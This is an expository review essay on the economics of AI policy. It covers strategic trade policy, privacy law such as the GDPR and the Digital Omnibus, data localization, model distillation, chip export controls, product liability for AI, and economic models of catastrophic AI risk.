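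The outcome depends on whose output Q measures. Suppose a = 0.1 and one country's AI industry produces twice as much as another's. If firms learn only from others in their own country, firms in the larger industry are about 7 percent more productive, since 2 to the power of 0.1 is 1.07. They can charge less and grow further, and in the model their country ends up with the entire world market. If firms learn equally from the whole world's output, Q is the same for everyone and neither country has an advantage. Goldfarb and Trefler place AI somewhere in between. The middle column below shows a case in which half of the exponent applies to national output and half to world output.

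| Size of the larger industry | Advantage if Q is national | Advantage if half the effect is national | Advantage if Q is global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the smaller | 7% | 3.5% | 0 |
| 10 times the smaller | 26% | 12% | 0 |

Nobody had measured the effect for AI. For memory chips in the 1980s, Irwin and Klenow had found that these benefits of scale were entirely international. AI methods also spread through journals, teaching, imitation and reverse engineering. But AI companies cluster in a few cities and go where particular researchers live. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, opened its first office outside Britain in Edmonton because Richard Sutton, a key inventor of reinforcement learning, lived there.

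Goldfarb and Trefler also support their claim that knowledge stays local by citing Azoulay and colleagues, who found that research in a field slows down when a star scientist dies. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the benefits of a star to other researchers depended more on working on the same subject than in the same place.

If knowledge stays within the country, Goldfarb and Trefler prefer research subsidies to tariffs, because subsidies act directly on the spillover. The growth models they draw on also give governments a reason not to pick winners. A leading firm has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because its invention partly replaces its own product, while a newcomer's takes the leader's customers. This advice is hard to reconcile with the Baidu example, in which the country gained by backing one firm.

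Canada was then funding an institute in Toronto, promoted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that aimed to graduate more machine-learning specialists than any other in the world. In their 2017 draft Goldfarb and Trefler were "supportive" of this plan, but in the book they credit it only with "potential benefits". They accept that training scientists is the most effective way to build a regional industry, although most attempts to build one fail. They worry that the graduates will leave. They suggest copying Singapore, which makes students repay their loans if they don't work there for a minimum number of years.

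Goldfarb and Trefler give three warnings about strategic trade policy. First, if the other country retaliates, both countries lose, and AI meets all the conditions that the political scientist Marc Busch identified as likely to lead to a trade war. Second, firms have an incentive to influence who gets the subsidies, and temporary help can become permanent. Support for Airbus had lasted more than four decades, and in 2016 the World Trade Organization found that $10 billion of that support broke its rules. It found comparable amounts for Boeing. Third, strategic trade policy succeeds by creating large and very profitable firms, which probably increase inequality. "This cannot be ignored," they write, though they do not include it in their models.

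### Five kinds of domestic rule

Governments can also favour their own firms without tariffs or subsidies, through what trade economists call behind-the-border regulation. Goldfarb and Trefler discuss five kinds and think four of them can easily serve as disguised protection.

Data localization rules restrict firms from sending a country's user data abroad. A government may sincerely want its own laws to protect its citizens' data, but the rules also keep the data from a foreign company's AI experts. They also do harm at home, because predictions get worse when nobody can combine data from several countries.

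Governments also hold valuable data. Ontario has health records for 14 million people, and letting only Canadian firms use them would give those firms a hidden subsidy. Goldfarb and Trefler compare this to the long dispute over whether Canada sells timber from public land too cheaply. Later research on China supports the concern. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman showed that government security contracts gave Chinese firms confidential data that improved their facial recognition software, and with another co-author they found that this increased China's exports of the technology.

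Rules for particular industries can have a similar effect. If each country required self-driving cars to record different information for crash investigators, carmakers would have to meet every country's requirements, and a government could write its rules to favor a domestic producer. Governments may also demand to see a program's source code to check it for discrimination or security flaws, which may expose a foreign firm's trade secrets. The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries, limited such demands.

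Privacy law is the exception. American negotiators treated strict Canadian privacy rules as a barrier to American exports and wanted Canada to weaken them. Goldfarb and Trefler argue that such rules harm a country's own firms more than foreign ones. Young firms usually grow in their home market first, so a strict law applies to most of their data, while a foreign rival can develop its product under looser rules. If Canada weakened its rules, American companies already operating there would benefit in the short run, but Canadian AI firms would gain on American ones in the long run.

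Negotiators should therefore worry less about disguised protectionism than about a race to the bottom, in which each country weakens its privacy law to keep its industry. Countries could prevent this by agreeing on common standards, but the TPP asked its members only to "endeavor" to exchange information about their rules and to "explore" ways of making them compatible, and trade lawyers give such words little force. Goldfarb and Trefler do not say how strict the common standard should be. They think economists are badly placed to decide, because the choice means weighing industry growth against the ethical value of privacy, or even a right to it.

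### What privacy law costs firms

Their main evidence comes from an earlier study by Goldfarb and Tucker of a European privacy rule that took effect in 2004 and made it harder for websites to collect data about their visitors. That study used a consistent measure across thousands of advertising campaigns and found that online advertisements in Europe became about 65 percent less effective, compared with earlier European advertisements and with those elsewhere, mainly in the United States. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on European privacy law, makes clear that the figure refers to banner advertisements and to how much they changed people's stated intention to buy. The figure does not show that sales or profits fell by 65 percent, or that European firms suffered more than foreign firms advertising on the same sites.

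The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and provided a much broader test. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, revised in February 2026, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones before and after the law. The European firms cut data storage by 26 percent and data processing by 15 percent relative to the American firms. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22 percent increase in the cost of data. Yet firms' total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data plays a small part in production.

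If data makes up just under 3 percent of a firm's costs, a 22 percent increase in the cost of data raises its total costs by 0.6 percent. For an AI company that spent 30 percent of its budget on data, total costs would rise by about 6.6 percent if it could not cut back. So the study suggests that privacy law is a minor burden for most firms, but it could be a serious one for the AI industry, which Goldfarb and Trefler were writing about.

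The burden on young firms matters most to their argument, and *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) has some evidence on how the effects varied with website size. Websites lost visits after the GDPR, and the losses were concentrated among smaller sites and those people visit for pleasure. The losses grew when regulators began enforcing the law, which suggests that preparing for the deadline was not the only cause.

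The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that target people inside it, and Jiménez Hernández puts the total number of firms affected at more than 20 million. American and European companies must therefore follow the same rules for their European users. European companies are at a disadvantage because nearly all their users may be European.

### Europe loosens its rules

In the years after the Toronto conference, the race to the bottom did not seem to be happening. Europe adopted the GDPR and kept it, despite looser rules in the United States. Then in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the package was meant to cut compliance costs for business, saving a projected 5 billion euros by 2029.

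The part of the Digital Omnibus that delays deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part on data is still under negotiation. On 21 October the member states agreed on a position that would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems without asking people for consent, on the basis of "legitimate interest". KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that many AI developers already rely on this basis, but its legality is disputed, and the new article would settle the matter in their favour. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

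The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and its political groups still disagreed widely in early October, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The privacy group noyb calls the member states' plan "digital expropriation".

The proposal looks like what Goldfarb and Trefler feared, since a jurisdiction with strict rules is relaxing them in a way that specifically helps AI developers. But one jurisdiction relaxing its rules does not yet amount to a race to the bottom. The proposal also simplifies rules on cookies and security incident reporting, so a general wish to reduce paperwork could explain part of the change.

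### AI in exported apps

Goldfarb and Trefler had almost no direct data on AI and trade, but Trefler later helped to provide some. In *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade* (2023), Sun and Trefler studied 35,575 popular mobile apps from 2015 to 2020. When someone opens an app made in another country, its developer is exporting a service. By 2020 almost half of TikTok's users were outside China, so the chapter's remark that no Chinese AI company was a household name abroad was already out of date.

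To estimate how much AI each app used, the researchers had a language model compare the apps' descriptions with the text of 63,679 AI patents owned by app developers. A closer match meant the app was more likely to use the patented method. Successful apps may also be able to afford more AI, so a simple comparison would confuse cause and effect. The researchers therefore predicted each app's use of AI from how plentiful AI expertise was in the developer's country and how heavily that type of app relied on AI, both of which were outside the developer's control.

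They found that AI multiplied an app's foreign users by about 14 on average (2.67 log points). The effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on cross-border data flows. If "half" refers to log points, the unit the researchers use for the main result, AI multiplied foreign users by about 4 in those countries.

The size of the effect is hard to take literally. An earlier paper by Trefler and Sun, *AI, Trade and Creative Destruction* (2022), used a different measure of AI and found that AI raised downloads sixfold. Countries with a lot of AI expertise may also have other strengths in the same kinds of app, such as investors who know how to build a social network. The finding about restrictions fits the chapter's view that localization holds back foreign firms. But the countries with strict rules are usually autocracies, which may obstruct foreign apps in other ways, and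 the result does not show that domestic apps gained.

Sun and Trefler also found large knowledge spillovers. Apps gained foreign users when their descriptions matched other firms' patents, even if their developers had no patents. This supports the idea that AI firms learn from one another, though the case for strategic trade policy depends on whether they do so across borders.

### Distillation

Chinese language models offer a more direct test. By late 2026 the best were some months behind the leading American models. OpenAI says that some knowledge leaked, though the short lag alone does not prove this, since China has many AI scientists of its own.

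The dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products.

Goldfarb and Trefler say AI knowledge can cross borders through imitation and reverse engineering, and they set cyber espionage aside as beyond their scope. Distillation is a kind of reverse engineering that works through trade, because a company that sells access to its model also gives buyers a chance to copy what it can do. A government that wants to keep the knowledge at home may have to limit the exports that its strategic policy was supposed to encourage.

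On Goldfarb and Trefler's theory, this weakens the case for subsidising a national AI industry but does not remove it. They conclude that the case holds only if international diffusion is not "rapid", and a lead of a few months can still be valuable if customers will pay much more for the best model.

### Chips as an instrument of policy

Goldfarb and Trefler mention hardware mainly as something firms can often rent from a cloud provider. They consider specialist staff the main fixed cost of AI, and they look for national advantage in scientists and data. They note at the start that the Pentagon was worried about Chinese AI, but they do not discuss national security in detail because, they say, it raises no trade issues specific to AI.

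In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it extended the controls a year later. Strategic trade policy usually helps a country's own firms sell more abroad, but these controls make them give up sales to slow a competing country. The government can do this because chips, unlike data and ideas, are rival goods.

The chapter's formula still helps to show a possible drawback of the controls. Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones, which raises the output of China's chip industry. If chipmakers learn mainly from others in their own country, the controls make Chinese chipmakers more productive over time. Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting restricted chips in data centres outside China.

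## Galasso and Luo on liability, and harms too large for ordinary remedies

Tort liability, like subsidies and export controls, influences which technologies firms develop. It is the legal duty to pay for harm that one has wrongfully caused, including harm from a defective product. In *Punishing Robots*, the last of the volume's policy chapters, Galasso and Luo (2019) argue that liability can either discourage or encourage invention. Many scholars had thought that it discouraged invention. Michael Porter, who studies business competition, wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

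### How liability can encourage invention

In Galasso and Luo's model, a firm already sells one product and may develop another. Each product has an expected profit b and a probability r of injuring someone. An injury costs the firm H on average. H accounts for the chance of a lawsuit, the damages, and the staff time and reputation that even a fully insured firm loses. Each product is therefore worth b − rH to the firm.

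The firm chooses how much effort, x, to put into research. This effort succeeds with probability x and costs x²/2. If it succeeds, the firm sells the new technology (N), and otherwise it keeps selling the old one (O). It therefore maximises

x(bN − rN H) + (1 − x)(bO − rO H) − x²/2

and the best level of effort is

x* = bN − bO + (rO − rN)H

The difference bN − bO is the extra profit from the new technology, and the last term is what the firm saves or loses in liability by switching to it. Suppose bN = 0.6, bO = 0.4 and rO = 0.2.

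| Cost of an injury to the firm (H) | Effort if the new technology is riskier (rN = 0.4) | Effort if it is safer (rN = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

When the firm pays nothing for injuries, it puts equal effort into both technologies. As H rises, it abandons the riskier one and puts more effort into the safer one, so liability changes the direction of innovation as well as slowing it. The firm still develops very profitable inventions when liability is high. If bN were 0.9, for example, it would still put an effort of 0.3 into the riskier technology at H = 1.

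H is what the firm loses when someone is injured, which may be much less than what the victim loses. The model therefore predicts what the firm will do, but not whether that is good for society.

### Lawsuits over medical devices

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the first large study of the question in 1993, using data on large American manufacturers from 1980 to 1984. When expected liability insurance costs were low or moderate, firms with higher costs did more research for their size, but the relationship was negative when costs were very high. The positive relationship was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes, which suggests that firms were redesigning products to make them safer. But this is a correlation, and inventive firms may pay more for insurance because their products are new.

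Galasso and Luo's own first study used changes in state law between 1985 and 2005, when some states capped the damages that patients could win from doctors for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses. Medical device patenting in a state fell by 15 percent on average after it introduced a cap. Galasso and Luo explain this through demand, since a doctor with less to fear from lawsuits has less reason to buy a monitor that warns of trouble. The fall was largest in fields where malpractice claims were most common, which fits their explanation. The fall did not affect the best patents, so the loss to patients may be smaller than the 15 percent figure suggests. It is less clear why inventors would respond so strongly to the law of their own state if they sell to doctors across the country.

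The third study, Galasso and Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), did find a large chilling effect. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. In a 2019 draft, Galasso and Luo report 651 lawsuits. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and DuPont's total revenue from supplying it was a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million.

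DuPont stopped supplying makers of any permanent implants, and other large suppliers also left the market. Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, whose supplies had continued. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. In the published paper, they call the effect on innovation "large and negative". In a later review of their research for Brookings, *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, they say implant patenting was about 35 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with patenting of other devices.

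All the statistical methods show a fall in patenting, but its size depends on the method. Two models designed for count data, reported in the paper's appendix, imply falls of about 14 and 27 percent. Patenting also fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from most liability, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

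Lawsuits against a product's own maker seem to do less damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, usually for about seven years, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new product of the same type. The decline ended soon after the lawsuit and did not spread to other types of product. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer. DuPont, by contrast, had earned so little from implants that it could leave the market.

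### Who should pay when an AI system causes harm

Galasso and Luo discuss how lawmakers should divide liability for AI between producers and users. The passenger in a fully self-driving car can do little to prevent a crash, so they expect more of the liability to move to the producer, which has data from its whole fleet. But as long as machines need supervision, users need a reason to pay attention and to train. A surgeon who operates with a robot, for instance, must know what to do if it fails.

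The European Union has moved towards producer liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A defect or causal link can be very hard to prove for an AI system, so courts may order the company to disclose evidence. They may also presume either one if the claim is plausible and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

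A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue AI developers and users who were at fault, including for harms the product directive does not cover, such as discrimination. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans injured by a faulty AI system will have a stronger claim than before under the product directive, but those unfairly rejected for a job by an AI system must still rely mostly on national rules of proof.

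American proposals differ on how to divide liability between AI producers and users. The AI LEAD Act would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm from them, according to a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. The RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclose information about their models. Doctors and lawyers who use AI would remain liable to their patients and clients, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

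Pressure on users can also make products safer. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. Courts cleared the scanners' manufacturers because hospitals had set up the machines incorrectly. According to the Brookings review, patents on radiation safety still rose by over 100 percent relative to other patents in the field, because hospitals now wanted safer scanners. Unlike these hospitals, users of a new AI system may not know about its dangers.

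Lawmakers also have to divide liability between the supplier of a component and the company that sells the finished product. Many AI products use a general-purpose model from another company, so something like the implant case could happen again. If start-ups go bankrupt and their victims sue the model's developer, the developer may stop serving hospitals or other risky customers. Galasso and Luo think suppliers should cover what a bankrupt producer cannot pay only if those suppliers can tell safe customers from unsafe ones at a reasonable cost.

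AI developers are better placed to do this than DuPont was. They can often monitor how customers use a model, charge more for risky uses, and change the model after selling access to it. The European directive makes both the manufacturer and the supplier liable when a component is defective. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would also void contracts forcing others to cover a frontier developer's liability. In the 1990s, the suppliers who stayed in the implant market demanded such contracts.

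Finally, lawmakers can leave courts to judge safety after an accident or have a federal regulator judge it beforehand. If the regulator's approval also shields a product from state lawsuits, this is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption makes liability more predictable, which encourages investment. But a regulator may set poor standards for a technology it does not yet understand, and may find them hard to change. Preemption has reduced lawsuits over medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that devices that had passed the strictest federal review were protected from state claims, and Galasso and Luo found that litigation over such devices then fell.

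Some proposals before Congress in 2026 included preemption. A bipartisan draft in June would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would give AI firms a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The Senate draft is closer to the exchange that Galasso and Luo describe, although overriding state AI laws does not necessarily bar ordinary injury claims.

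The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, would instead let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. One of its sponsors called the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling" in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The news site Transformer (December 2026), in "The strongest AI bills yet", reports that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers would have less certainty than the makers of approved medical devices, but victims could still sue if the evaluators missed a danger.

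### When the damage exceeds the firm's worth

Liability affects a company's decisions only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 0.1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million, or one cent for each dollar of expected harm. If it could remove the risk for $100 million, society would gain $900 million, but the company would be $90 million worse off.

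A bankrupt company escapes paying for the harm it caused even when its responsibility is known. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). It differs from the problem that worried Jin, in which firms escaped the cost of data breaches because nobody could trace the harm to them.

The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion, but much of that value is expected future profits, which could disappear in the same disaster. Strict liability, which the Future of Life Institute's bill would impose, makes a company pay even if it was careful, but does not increase the amount it can pay.

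Compulsory insurance would make the company pay in advance. For full cover of $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion, equal to the expected harm, and the insurer would have reason to charge less if the company took precautions. But few if any insurers could pay such a claim. If the law required only $100 billion of cover, the fair premium would fall to $100 million. Galasso and Luo add that insurers may refuse to cover a new technology because they have too little data on accidents, and that high premiums could keep small firms out. For nuclear power in the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a compromise. It makes reactor operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but caps their total liability, now at roughly $16 billion.

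The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Companies would then pay before a catastrophe, when they might no longer be able to.

Suppose the company in the example also has a 10 percent chance of a warning accident that does $5 million of harm. To make the company pay for the remaining $990 million of expected harm, a court would have to award $9.9 billion after the warning, almost everything the company has. If the chance of a warning were 1 percent, the award would have to be $99 billion, which the company could not pay. The remedy works only if warnings are much more common than disasters.

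Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and companies would have more reason to hide small accidents. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Punitive damages of $9.9 billion would be 1,980 times the $5 million in compensation.

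A government could instead require companies to get approval before they release a model. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation works better than liability when firms cannot pay for the harm they cause, and that liability works better when firms understand their risks better than a regulator does. Both conditions seem to hold for the most advanced AI, so his argument does not settle the choice.

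A regulator with too little information may approve a dangerous model or delay a useful one. Approval before release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Evaluators inside companies, as in the SAFE AI Act draft, would help with both problems, but they could not inspect developers abroad.

### Economists on catastrophic risk

The 2019 volume mostly set superintelligent machines aside, but one of its editors, Ajay Agrawal, has since helped bring them into mainstream economics. With Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, he wrote the NBER paper *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Safety risks are one of the paper's nine "grand challenges" for economists.

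The Stanford economist Charles Jones had already shown how standard tools could apply to human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he considers a technology that makes consumption grow by a rate g each year but has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

g / δ > v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses growth of 10 percent, a risk of 1 percent and an initial v of 6. Since 10 is more than 6, society should start. But people value life more relative to extra consumption as they get richer, so v rises until society should stop.

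The stopping point depends on how quickly the satisfaction people get from extra consumption declines. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should stop after 40 years, when v reaches 10 and the cumulative risk of extinction is 33 percent. If satisfaction levels off faster, with a standard measure of curvature at 2 instead of 1, society should stop after about four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of about 4 percent. Jones also finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI would help them live longer, because AI could then save lives as well as end them.

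In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), also for the NBER, Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers assign to preventing a death. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. He concludes that it could be worth spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing the risk from A.I., even ignoring future generations. The right amount depends on how much risk the spending would remove, which is very uncertain.

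These results are a good argument that ordinary economic tools extend to catastrophic risk. Jones values lives as an official would when deciding whether to build a safer road, and his method justifies a large budget for safety without unusual ethical assumptions.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that the tasks machines still do badly will act as weak links and slow the economic gains from AI. This could strengthen the case for caution. In his earlier formula, if AI made consumption grow by 5 percent a year instead of 10, at the same 1 percent risk, the ratio of growth to risk would be 5, below the initial v of 6, so society should not start at all.

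Economists also disagree about how fast to adopt a technology whose dangers are unknown. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), find that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the dangers over time. Joshua Gans, another editor of the 2019 volume, argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that people may discover harms only by using the technology, which would be a reason to adopt it sooner, especially if they can reverse the decision. As with punitive damages for near misses, much depends on whether small accidents come before large ones.

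The first argument against extending these tools is that the risk of extinction is hard to estimate. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, his model would support using AI for decades at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, but not at all at 5 percent. AI researchers' guesses differ by at least that much, and there is no record of past extinctions to test them against.

Martin Weitzman raised a more basic problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its severity rises, the expected loss has no upper limit. The result of a cost-benefit analysis then depends on where the analyst cuts off the range of possible losses. William Nordhaus replied that this happens only under special assumptions about probabilities and preferences. It is hard to know whether those assumptions hold for AI.

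Liability also requires an identifiable defendant. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), written for an NBER volume on transformative AI, ask what institutions markets will need when AI systems carry out long tasks with little human oversight. If nobody can tell whose system caused a loss, no firm will expect to pay for it, and H is zero in Galasso and Luo's model. Liability may also fail after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the courts.

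Finally, Jones's formula assumes that a single society gets all the benefits, bears all the risk and can decide when to stop. A company or country in a race gets much of the benefit of going ahead, while most of the risk falls on others. Economists have developed a theory of international agreements, largely for environmental problems, but one of its main findings is that each country is tempted to leave the sacrifices to others.
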